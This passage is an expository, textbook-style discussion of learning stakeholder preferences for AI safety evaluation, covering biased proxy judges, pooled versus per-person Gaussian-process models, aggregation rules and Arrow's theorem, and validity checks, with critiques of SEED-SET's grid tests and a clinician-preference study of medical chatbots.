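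where Δ is the error that remains because the proxy's scores, however stretched, don't fit human preferences. For 50 plans and 200 human answers, the proxy helps if Δ is below 0.12. With 2,000 answers, Δ has to be below 0.012. (The unit is log loss, on which guessing at random scores 0.69.) A mediocre proxy is therefore useful at the start of an evaluation and harmful later.

Their method chooses how much weight to give the proxies by estimating how well each setting predicts human answers left out of the fit. The researchers tested it with 21 language models and human votes on chatbot responses. With fewer than 800 human comparisons of 20 chatbots, a model based only on the human votes sometimes failed to produce finite scores, but the combined method already ranked the chatbots well. But the combined method treats all the human voters as a single judge, which would be a mistake on a grid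 where residents and the data centre want different things.

Evaluators also have to decide which questions to ask people. The usual measure of information gain is misleading because an answer from a biased judge may reveal more about the bias than about the stakeholder. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, include the bias in the rule that selects comparisons. This reduced the average shortfall of the resulting decisions by 29.1% compared with a matched rule that left the bias out.

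For the grid, it would be sensible to have the proxy answer several hundred questions in both orders, then ask each resident about 40 questions. Holding about ten random pairs out of the fit would show whether the corrected model predicts residents' choices better than the proxy alone. For plans unlike any that residents have judged, the estimate still comes from the proxy, and the error bars will reflect this only if the prior on δ allows for a proxy that is badly wrong.

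## Combining stakeholders who disagree

The GP preference model describes one person's preferences. If evaluators fit it to a whole panel's answers without recording who gave each one, they assume that everyone has the same utility function and that all disagreement is noise.

Suppose 60% of a panel always choose the rural grid plan over the cheap one and 40% always choose the cheap one. With enough answers, the model estimates a utility gap of 0.36λ between the plans, because Φ(0.36/√2) is 0.60. That estimate would be right for one person with a slight preference for the rural plan, but nobody on the panel is like that. Collecting more answers doesn't fix this, because the error bar reflects how little data there is and not how much the panel disagrees. After 1,000 answers, the estimate is 0.36λ ± 0.06λ.

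Asking panel members the same question twice exposes the mistake. The pooled model predicts that each will repeat their answer 52% of the time, but everyone on this panel does so every time. As with the farmland metric, the model lacks an input that affects the answers, in this case who is answering.

### What pooled answers estimate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a missing input "hidden context" and work out its effect on what a pooled model learns. They assume unlimited answers about randomly chosen pairs, a separate score for each option and the logistic formula of Bradley and Terry. Under these conditions, the fitted scores rank the options by *Borda count*, which is an option's average chance of beating the others. Borda count is also an old voting rule, so people who pool answers this way are in effect applying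 that rule, even if they don't intend to.

The winner of that election can be a plan that most people like less than another plan. Say the 60% rank the rural plan first, the mixed plan second and the cheap plan last, while the 40% rank the mixed plan first, then the cheap plan and then the rural plan.

| Plan | Against rural | Against mixed | Against cheap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
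| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Cheap | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The rural plan beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but the mixed plan has the highest average win rate. A logistic model fitted to these answers predicts that the mixed plan will beat the rural one 58% of the time, although it won only 40% of their actual comparisons. The theorem doesn't cover the probit formula, but the probit fit gives nearly the same figure here, 59%. If an acquisition function chooses the pairs, they are no longer random, and a plan's score also depends partly on which plans it was compared with.

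Pooling also loses the strength of people's preferences. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college. If leaving it out raises utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and lowers it by 2.0 for the other 20%, average utility falls by 0.32, but the comparisons still favour leaving it out by four to one.

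Pooling preserves the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. That is a strong condition for a power grid, where opinions probably differ more about some plans than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no fixed procedure can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. In their set-up, people make no errors, so a mild preference and an intense one produce the same answer.

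If nobody recorded who answered, evaluators can still look for signs of disagreement. The same paper proposes giving every option a distribution of utilities, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ of its own, so that

P(y over y′) = Φ( (μ − μ′) / √(σ² + σ′²) )

The researchers tried this on comparisons of chatbot replies, half of which people had judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the two combined. The researchers then tested the models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25% of these prompts. Two distributional models that ranked replies by a very low quantile of utility instead of the mean did so for 20% and 13%, but were about two percentage points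 less accurate on helpfulness.

For the grid, a low quantile would protect a minority that strongly dislikes a plan. But σ includes both disagreement between people and each person's own inconsistency, and we can't separate them with only one anonymous answer per person. Recording who answered takes no extra work and avoids the problem.

### Models that keep people apart

With names attached to the answers, evaluators can fit a separate GP to each person. This needs a lot of answers from everyone, because nothing learned about one resident helps with the next. In 2012, Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, proposed a model in which people share a few underlying functions and differ in how much weight they give each. For person u,

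h_u(y) − h_u(y′) = w_u1 s₁(y, y′) + w_u2 s₂(y, y′) + …

Each shared function s has a GP prior and measures how strongly one way of judging outcomes favours y over y′. For the grid, s₁ might represent a preference for rural service and s₂ a preference for low cost. Once the panel's answers have determined these functions, a new member's answers need to determine only a few weights. The method can also predict the weights from personal details such as age or region.

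The three cases below test it with 100 users per dataset and 20 training comparisons per user. The figures are error rates on new comparisons.

| Data | Shared functions | Shared functions and personal details | Separate GP for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of sushi | 16.3% | 17.1% | 18.7% |
| Films | 16.6% | 18.2% | 21.7% |
| Party votes, 2010 UK election | 12.3% | 19.9% | 30.0% |

Sharing across users helped every time. Another method, which learns a common GP prior for all users, did about as well on sushi and films and better on the election (7.7%), but took longer to train. Including personal details made the results worse. Houlsby and colleagues attributed this to users with similar details not having similar preferences. Taste in films may be a poor guide here, since where people live affects their electricity supply more than their view of a film. Still, the result is a reason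 to check whether rural residents agree with each other before using one resident's answers to represent them all.

Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, add a consensus function t, which everyone shares in full:

h_u(y) = t(y) + w_u1 v₁(y) + w_u2 v₂(y) + …

The remaining terms describe how person u departs from the consensus. The consensus and the functions v all have GP priors, which shrink any v not needed to explain the data towards zero, so nobody has to know the number of these functions in advance. A person who has answered very few questions gets predictions close to the consensus.

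The table gives the share of new comparisons each method predicted correctly on sushi data.

| People | Training comparisons per person | One pooled GP | One GP per person | Houlsby and colleagues | Simpson and Gurevych |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 65% | 67% | 69% | 71% |
| 100 | 20 | 65% | 83% | 83% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 65% | 75% | 76% | 76% |

The pooled GP stayed at 65% however many answers it was given. Separate GPs did nearly as well as the shared models once each person had answered 20 questions, so they may be good enough for a small panel whose members have an hour each. The shared models are most useful when people have only a few minutes.

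Simpson and Gurevych also used data from 1,442 crowd workers who judged which of two arguments was more convincing. Their model predicted the consensus with 79% accuracy, compared with 77% for a pooled GP. For individual workers' choices, the figures were 72% and 71%. These gains are small, but the model's rankings were significantly better in both cases. An older method, which estimates how accurate each worker is and treats disagreement as error, did worst on both tasks. It would be a particularly bad choice for a grid, because it would treat a minority that consistently disagreed with the majority as inaccurate and give its answers less weight.

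The consensus function doesn't settle what to do about disagreement. If the utility gap between two plans is +1 for 60% of a panel and −1 for the other 40%, the model keeps individual departures from the consensus as small as it can, which puts the consensus near the average of 0.2. Nobody on the panel holds that view, and a panel with the proportions reversed would give −0.2. The crowd model also records each person's position, but evaluators still have to decide how to combine or report those positions. Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial doesn't address this problem, apart from noting that the several utilities in their model of conflicting preferences could belong to different people.

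### Adding utilities

The simplest way to combine utilities is to add them up, as in this example with two stakeholders and two plans.

| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total with stakeholder 2's utilities doubled | 1.0 | 1.2 |

X wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If stakeholder 2's utilities and noise λ are both doubled, Y wins by 1.2 to 1.0, but every predicted choice stays the same because choices depend only on the ratio of utilities to noise. Any factor above 4/3 makes Y win, and the right factor cannot be determined from any number of comparisons.

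Software has to pick a scale for each person's utility, and every choice favours somebody. Setting λ to 1 for everyone measures utility in units of each person's own inconsistency, so careful people count for more than careless people who feel just as strongly. Setting the prior variance to 1 for everyone gives people roughly equal influence, even if one barely cares which plan wins and another depends on the grid for medical equipment. Both settings are common, and harmless, when modelling a single person.

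The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it meaningless to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). People do compare utilities in ordinary life, for instance when they agree that one person losing power for a week is worse than another paying two dollars more a month. Evaluators can make such comparisons too, but they have to use their own judgment because the GP doesn't provide them.

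### Other rules for combining preferences

Suppose evaluators have asked enough extra questions to measure each stakeholder's utility as a gain over leaving the grid as it is, and have set the utility of each stakeholder's best plan to 1. They are choosing among four plans, one of which builds the rural sites in phases.

| Plan | Resident | Data centre | Sum | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
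| Rural | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Phased | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Mixed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Cheap | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The rural plan has the highest sum. *Maximin*, which picks the plan whose worst-off stakeholder does best, selects the mixed plan. The *Nash product*, which multiplies the gains, is highest for the phased plan. The next table shows which plan each rule selects when the data centre's utilities change scale or starting point.

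| Rule | Winner | Winner if the data centre's utilities double | Winner if they all rise by 0.5 | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Rural | Cheap | Rural | A unit of utility is worth the same to everyone |
| Maximin | Mixed | Phased | Phased | Evaluators can tell who is worse off, and only that person counts |
| Nash product | Phased | Phased | Rural | Everyone's zero is a meaningful fallback, such as no new generators |
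| Sum after rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 | Rural and cheap tie | No change | No change | Everyone has equally much at stake in this list of plans |
| Borda count | All four tie | No change | No change | Ranks are enough |

The Nash product does not require the missing common scale for stakeholders' utilities, but it does require the missing zero point. The sum requires the scale but not the zero, and maximin requires both. The extra questions about acceptability are therefore more valuable than they first seem, because they let a reference outcome such as the present grid serve as the zero for the Nash product.

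Rescaling removes both problems but makes the result depend on which plans are listed. If we add a fifth plan that the resident finds middling and the data centre rates at −1.9, the data centre's differences between the other four plans shrink to a third of their size. The rural plan then beats the cheap one by 1.69 to 1.00 instead of tying with it, even though nobody would have chosen the fifth plan. Borda count has a similar weakness. It also gives every plan the same score when two stakeholders rank the plans in exactly opposite orders.

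Evaluators who don't want to compare people can reject only those plans that are worse for everyone than some other plan. Here that rule rejects nothing, since every plan that is better for the resident is worse for the data centre. It would still be useful for filtering a list of thousands of plans.

### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to look for a better rule, but Arrow proved in 1951 that there is a limit to what any rule based on rankings can do. His theorem is about a *social welfare function*, which takes a ranking of the same alternatives from each of a fixed, finite number of people and returns a collective preference. Rankings may contain ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives five conditions:

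- Unrestricted domain: the function accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective preference between x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

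The theorem states that if there are more than two alternatives, no social welfare function satisfies all five.

Majority voting on each pair of plans fails the condition of social ordering. If three residents rank three plans ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Borda count always gives a ranking but fails independence. In the panel with the 60 to 40 split, the mixed plan ranked above the rural one only because the cheap plan was on the list. If evaluators remove the cheap plan, the rural plan wins by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about the other two.

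The theorem restricts safety evaluations less than it seems to. Its conditions must hold for every combination of rankings, and evaluators often know something about the rankings in advance. If the plans differ only in budget, and each person has an ideal budget and likes plans less the further they are from it, majority voting among an odd number of voters never produces a cycle. This would rarely apply to the grid, which has four metrics. Evaluators can also knowingly give up independence and fix the list of plans before anyone sees the answers. Or they can use more than rankings, as the sum and the Nash product do. Measuring each person's utility more precisely isn't enough for that, because the obstacle is comparing utilities between people.

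### SEED-SET's tests with several stakeholders

Parashar and colleagues ran two tests on the 30-bus grid with more than one stakeholder, using a language model to answer for all of them. The simpler test is the switch from high priority coverage to low cost, which the paper presents as a change from stakeholder A to stakeholder B. The search served each in turn, but the test doesn't combine their preferences, so it doesn't show which plan to recommend if A and B share a grid.

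The other test does combine preferences. The researchers gave GPT-4o a prompt listing four groups and the metrics each cares about, and asked it to favour the scenario that best leads to a compromise, "balancing their values fairly". They then removed one word from one group's list.

| Group | Original list | Changed list |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Fairness, priority | Fairness, priority |
| Utility operator | Resilience, cost | Resilience |
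| Community advocate | Fairness, priority | Fairness, priority |
| Market operator | Cost | Cost |

With the original list, the search settled on plans that cost much less but scored lower on priority coverage. Removing cost from the utility operator's list led the search to plans with higher coverage and higher cost. Parashar and colleagues explain that the original list automatically gives cost more weight because one more group mentions it.

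That explanation is plausible, but it also reveals a problem with the test. Cost and priority coverage each appear twice in the original list, while in the changed list cost appears once and priority coverage still appears twice. A program that gave each metric one point per mention would shift in the same direction, so we can't tell from the result whether GPT-4o was balancing the groups' interests or just counting mentions. Such a count would also depend heavily on how stakeholders are grouped. The policymaker and the community advocate have identical lists, so merging them into one "public interest" group would halve the weight of fairness and priority coverage. Splitting the market operator into buyers and sellers would double the weight that its entry gives to cost.

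The weights in this test therefore come partly from the researchers, who chose the groups and wrote their lists, and partly from GPT-4o's reading of "fairly", which might approximate a sum, maximin or something that changes from one comparison to the next. No member of any group took part; according to the paper's ethics statement, the work involved no human subjects. The paper reports only the final cost and coverage, so there is no independent measure of how good the compromises were.

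Asking for the compromise inside each question also creates a technical problem, because the GP learns one utility function with the trade-off between groups already mixed in, and evaluators can't separate it out afterwards. If the utility operator objects that its interests counted for too little, the evaluators have to rewrite the prompt and start again. Learning a separate utility function for each group takes roughly four times as many answers here, but all the groups share one metrics model, and the combining rule becomes a line of arithmetic that anyone can read and change. Evaluators could then show the winning plans under several rules and sets of weights without asking another question.

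### Reporting the disagreement

A safety evaluation doesn't always have to produce one winner. Long (2025), in *Embracing Ambiguity*, proposes reporting how much stakeholders differ. Long's subject is text-generating models, and x stands for settings such as temperature. Stakeholders differ in the prompts they are likely to send, the settings they use and the risk they tolerate. If R_s(x) is the risk to stakeholder s at setting x, the *disagreement index* is

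Disagree(x) = variance of R_s(x) across stakeholders

Suppose three groups each face a risk of 0.15 at one setting, and risks of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.35 at another. The average is 0.15 at both settings, but the index, which is the variance of the risks, is 0 at the first and 0.02 at the second. The index doesn't show which groups face the higher risk, because risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 have the same variance as risks of 0.3, 0.3 and 0. Long's proposed report therefore also includes the risk for each stakeholder.

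Long's risks are estimates of harm on a common scale, so taking their variance makes sense. Utilities learned from comparisons have no common scale, so a version that works for the grid would use the probability that each stakeholder prefers a plan to some fixed reference plan. This probability doesn't change if the stakeholder's utility and noise both double. For the panel that splits 60 to 40, the probabilities are 1 and 0, and their variance is 0.24. For a panel of people who would each choose the plan 60% of the time, the variance is zero. The pooled GP can't distinguish these two panels.

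Long also argues against using a standard GP for the risk itself, because it may smooth over distinct ways of failing. For example, if 90% of outputs at some setting have a harm score of 0.05 and 10% have a score of 0.95, the mean is 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.27. A normal distribution with those values gives less than a 1% chance of a score above 0.8, but the real chance is 10%.

The alternative is a *Dirichlet process mixture*, which models the scores as coming from several clusters and infers the number of clusters from the data. In Long's version, the probability of each cluster depends on the setting, the prompt and the stakeholder. On artificial data with three kinds of harm, Long reports that a GP followed the smooth trends but often underestimated the risk of catastrophic outcomes, while the mixture recovered the safe region. The mixture had an advantage because the data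 were generated from one. In a study of an open language model, average toxicity was low at many settings, but the worst outputs got much worse at some of those settings, and disagreement peaked near the edge of the safe region.

Both studies use simulated stakeholders. Long bases the stakeholders' sensitivity on the spread of toxicity ratings in a public dataset of online comments. Long describes the simulation as a way to find contentious settings before consulting real communities, and leaves studies with people to future work. The peak near the edge of the safe region is therefore an untested prediction about people.

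Clusters can also group people with similar preferences. Simpson and Gurevych discuss earlier work that does this, and object that a model with strict groups can't learn from partial overlap, such as two people who like the same genre of music but disagree about all the others. A resident and a data-centre owner who both want steady voltage would be similar. For a panel with two firmly opposed camps, though, clusters would show the split more plainly than weights on shared functions.

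### Who answers, and how honestly

Every method in this section assumes the panel has already been chosen. When answers are pooled, people who answer more questions have proportionally more influence. If twenty residents and one data-centre manager answer 50 questions each, the residents supply 95% of the data. Weighting the two groups equally gives the manager as much influence as all twenty residents. Neither approach is neutral, and there are arguments for weighting by population, by how much each group stands to lose, or by who pays. Someone has to choose the weights, and the people best placed to object may not be on the panel. Where the generators go could affect children, future residents and customers in the next district.

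People who know how evaluators will use their answers may also have a reason to lie. SEED-SET assumes that they don't. Borda count is well known to reward misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that models fitted to pooled comparisons have the same problem. In the panel with three plans, the mixed plan won with an average of 70% to the rural plan's 60%. If all the rural residents pretended to prefer the cheap plan to the mixed one, the mixed plan's average would fall to 40%, the cheap plan's would rise to 50%, and the rural plan would win. The rural plan would still win if only slightly more than a third of them did this.

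Repeating questions won't catch stakeholders who answer strategically, because they can do so consistently. Their consistency can even give them more influence on the combined result. If evaluators set λ to 1 for everyone and add up the utilities, a stakeholder who always follows a simple rule will seem to have stronger preferences than one who weighs each case.

Switching to another rule offers only partial protection. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any deterministic rule that accepts all rankings and picks a single winner from at least three possible winners is either open to such manipulation or a dictatorship. The incentive to manipulate is weaker when the result is a list of scenarios for people to examine instead of a decision about where to build. But it remains, because stakeholders include the company responsible for the system. A company that would rather not have its drone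 tested near petrol stations could rate those outcomes as unremarkable, and a search that relied on its answers would run its simulations on other scenarios. Running a separate search for each stakeholder limits the damage, because the company's answers can't affect the residents' search.

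## Checking whether the learned preference measures safety

A utility learned from stakeholders' honest answers may still not measure safety. The data contain only choices between pairs of plans, and evaluators attach the label "safety" or "fairness" to the result. The fitted model may predict the choices badly, or predict them well but with the wrong degree of confidence. Even if its predictions are accurate and well calibrated, the choices may depend on something other than safety. Each of these problems needs its own test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking a model trained on comparisons by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

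### Accuracy and calibration

To test accuracy, evaluators set aside some randomly chosen comparisons, fit the model to the rest and count how many of the held-out choices it predicts correctly. The resulting accuracy needs a benchmark. If "always pick the cheaper plan" predicts 78% of a resident's choices, a GP that predicts 80% has learned little beyond cost. The resident's own inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be, and evaluators can estimate that limit by repeating questions. They also need enough held-out answers to measure accuracy precisely. With 15 answers from one resident, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of ten percentage points, and with 300 answers from twenty residents the error falls to about two.

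A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. When it gives a plan a 75% chance of winning a comparison, residents should choose that plan about 75% of the time. Evaluators can group the held-out comparisons by predicted probability and check each group's prediction against the share of answers that matched it. With 60 answers in a group, that share has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a small panel can reveal only large errors.

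The log loss reflects both accuracy and calibration in a single number. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the resident made. Guessing at random scores 0.69, and lower is better. Suppose two models each predict 80% of choices correctly. One is always 80% confident and scores 0.50, while the other is always 95% confident and scores 0.64. Overconfidence removes almost three-quarters of the second model's advantage over guessing. Calibration matters because acquisition functions and error bars both depend on the predicted probabilities.

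A model can be calibrated across a panel and still misrepresent every member. In the panel that splits 60 to 40, the pooled model gives the rural plan a 60% chance and 60% of the answers favour it, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Yet every member is certain of their preference, so the 60% figure is wrong for each of them. Evaluators should therefore check calibration for each person, or at least for each group.

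### Construct validity

Good predictions show that the model has learned how residents answer the questionnaire, but those answers may not measure fairness or safety. This is a question of *construct validity*, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it is claimed to measure. The paper cites work by Jacobs and Wallach showing that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target.

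Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, separate two kinds of thing that a claim can be about. A *criterion* is directly measurable, like accuracy on a set of textbook problems. A *construct* is abstract, like mathematical reasoning, and people can measure it only through indirect signs. The further a claim goes beyond what someone measured, the more evidence it needs. Applied to the grid, the distinction looks like this:

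| Claim | What the claim is about | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Residents would choose plan A over plan B in this questionnaire | The criterion that evaluators measured | Accurate predictions of new choices, across the full range of plans |
| Residents would vote for plan A at a public meeting | A different criterion | Data that link questionnaire answers to votes |
| Plan A is fair to rural residents | A construct | A definition of fairness, and several independent signs that the utility follows it |
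| Plan A is safe enough to build | A construct and a threshold | The same for safety, plus a limit that people have agreed on |

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a measurement too weak for a broad claim can still support a narrow one. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A learned utility can therefore be good evidence for the first claim in the table but poor evidence for the last.

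Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe four levels of measurement in the social sciences. Researchers start with a background concept, which includes everything people mean by a word such as "fairness". They narrow it to an explicit definition, build instruments that follow the definition, and use them to produce measurements. Wallach and colleagues object that machine-learning researchers often skip the definition. SEED-SET does this with voltage "fairness", which measures equal quality of supply and not who gets the generators. Writing the definition down would let residents dispute it without knowing any statistics, which Wallach and colleagues see as one of the main benefits of the extra step.

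They also list seven ways to examine validity. For a utility that evaluators want to call "acceptability to rural residents", each suggests a practical check:

| Kind of validity | Question | Possible check on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | Show residents the plans with the highest and lowest utilities |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the concept? | Ask residents what the four metrics leave out, such as farmland |
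| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Compare it with residents' judgments of complete plans |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Check that it isn't just a measure of low cost |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know? | See whether residents who have had long outages value resilience more |
| Predictive | Does it predict related events? | See whether plans with low utility draw more formal objections |
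| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Find out which districts lose power if planners maximise it |

No single check is decisive. The convergent check is weaker here than in an established field, because nobody has a validated measure of acceptability to compare with. The content check may be the most useful, since it can reveal a missing metric before anyone collects data. Wallach and colleagues imagine researchers listing the ways text can demean social groups, and members of those groups pointing out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". An engineer could easily miss something similar about life in a rural district.

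These checks are needed even when judges agree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes how researchers at UCLA classified television programmes by violence. They concentrated on getting their coders to agree, and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. A precise written rule makes judges consistent even when it does not match what the public means by a word like "violence".

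### SEED-SET's preference score

The formula that Parashar and colleagues used to grade searches on the grid, priority coverage minus half the cost, doesn't always agree with the rule in GPT-4o's prompt. If one plan has higher priority by p and costs c more, the rule picks it when p > 0.5 and the score picks it when p > c/2. They disagree in two situations:

| Priority gap | Extra cost | The rule picks | The score picks |
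|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.5 | More than twice the priority gap | The plan with higher priority | The cheaper plan |
| 0.5 or less | Above zero, but less than twice the priority gap | The cheaper plan | The plan with higher priority |

How often the rule and the score disagree depends on the plans. Suppose the differences between random plans are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for priority and 2 for cost. The rule and the score then disagree on 13% of pairs if priority and cost are unrelated, and on 21% if higher-priority plans tend to cost more, with a correlation of 0.5. A method could therefore lose points for following the prompt correctly.

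The TrueSkill ratings avoid this problem because they come from the language model's choices, not from the formula. If the search is working, later outcomes in a run should get higher ratings. But each outcome competes only with others from its own run. A run full of excellent plans and a run full of terrible ones would have about the same average rating, so TrueSkill can show that a search improved over time but not that one method found better plans than another. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't directly comparable between methods. Comparing outcomes from different runs with each other would fix this.

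The judge is also the language model whose choices trained the GP. If GPT-4o consistently misread a certain kind of plan, the learned utility and the ratings would both contain the mistake.

Neither grade measures how well the learned utility predicts new choices. Asking GPT-4o about a few hundred new random pairs would have tested the utility's accuracy and calibration for the proxy at very little cost. Construct validity is outside the paper's aims. In their ethics statement, Parashar and colleagues decline to comment on whether any ethical criterion is correct. This is reasonable for a search method, but it leaves the problem to whoever writes the criterion. The only comparison with human records was the travel-mode study, which was about choosing transport.

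According to MIT News, the researchers still need a user study to see whether SEED-SET's scenarios help with real decisions. Such a study could give one group of grid planners SEED-SET's scenarios and another group random ones, then count the problems each group finds that residents independently judge to be serious. This would test the method without anyone having to write down the true utility.

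### Clinicians' preferences and clinical safety

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares what medical experts prefer with what they consider safe. It uses data from MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians assess language models' answers to clinical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 pairwise comparisons of answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria that included harmlessness and accuracy. The researchers counted a rating of −1 or −2 as a failure because it meant the answer could mislead someone or endanger a patient.

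The published results cover 12 of the 13 models. All 12 are well behind today's best systems, so the failure rates are more useful for judging the evaluation method than current AI.

| Model, most preferred first | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
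| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| QwenVl Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The most preferred model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, 18.0%. Someone who chose a model by preference alone would have picked it over DeepSeek-Chat, which failed 5.0% of the time. This doesn't mean that clinicians generally preferred the more harmful models, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed 7.2% of the time, ranked second and DeepSeek-Chat ranked third.

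Some of the paper's statements don't match its table. Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the table gives −0.06 for the preference score and +0.11 for the position in the ranking. If "preference" means the score, a negative correlation would mean that preferred models fail less often, which is the opposite of what the paper argues. If it means the position, with 1 as the best, a negative correlation would support the argument. With only 12 models, a correlation of −0.06 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.5. They also write that some of the most preferred models have negative average ratings for harmlessness and accuracy. In the table, every average for harmlessness is positive, and the only negative average for accuracy belongs to QwenVl Max, which ranked ninth.

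A deeper problem is that the models faced different cases. Only models that accept images had to interpret electrocardiograms, and 87% of their answers about those were inaccurate. Hard cases raise a model's failure rate but don't necessarily lower its preference score, because both answers in a comparison are about the same case. Suppose model A fails on 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, while model B fails on 6% and 40%. Model A is safer on both kinds, but if 80% of A's cases are hard and only 20% of B's are, A's overall failure rate is 24% and B's is 13%. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that the cases differed and warn against using the table to rank the models by safety. For the same reason, the table is weak evidence about whether preference follows safety.

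Individual comparisons are better evidence because they hold the case constant. The researchers had complete data on both answers for 5,168 comparisons, including ratings from the clinician who made the choice. They report the contradiction rate, which is how often the chosen answer was rated lower than the rejected one, and how often it was rated no higher. The other columns can be calculated from these two figures.

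| Criterion | Chosen answer rated lower | Rated the same | Rated higher | Share rated higher when the ratings differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% | 96% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 39–46% of choices the chosen answer had no safety advantage on a given criterion, and that in 19.8% it had none on any criterion. Most of these cases are ties, however. When clinicians rated one answer as less harmful than the other, they chose it 93% of the time. Ratings and choices therefore agree far more closely than the paper's title suggests, although the agreement may be somewhat inflated because a clinician who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything.

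The ties are more troubling than the contradictions, because a preference between two equally rated answers looks the same whether both are excellent or both are dangerous.

To find out what drove the choices, the researchers fitted separate logistic models to different groups of features. They measured fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't help to predict choices and 1 if they predict them perfectly. The pseudo-R² was 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness ratings, and 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features. It was 0.0002 for whether an answer refused to help or referred the patient elsewhere, so clinicians don't seem to have penalised caution as such. For all the features together, it was 0.731.

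The paper concludes that surface features outweigh safety, but the difference is small and the two groups of features share most of their predictive power. Adding the other features to the safety ratings raises the fit by 0.18, and adding the safety ratings and behaviour to the surface features raises it by 0.14. Classing completeness as a surface feature is also questionable in medicine, since an answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe.

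Length is a more convincing example of a surface effect. Winning answers were longer on average, but long answers failed on harmlessness 50% of the time, compared with 23% for short ones. Harder cases may explain part of this, because they probably call for longer answers. Both rates are higher than any model's overall rate in the main table, so the two analyses can't have used the same ratings.

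Elhassan and colleagues propose an adjusted ranking. They reversed each choice where the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Several of the more cautious models moved up. Judging by the contradiction rates, the rule reverses at most about 6% of comparisons, and it leaves ties between two dangerous answers unchanged. The adjusted ranking is also still relative, so one model would come first even if all of them gave dangerous advice.

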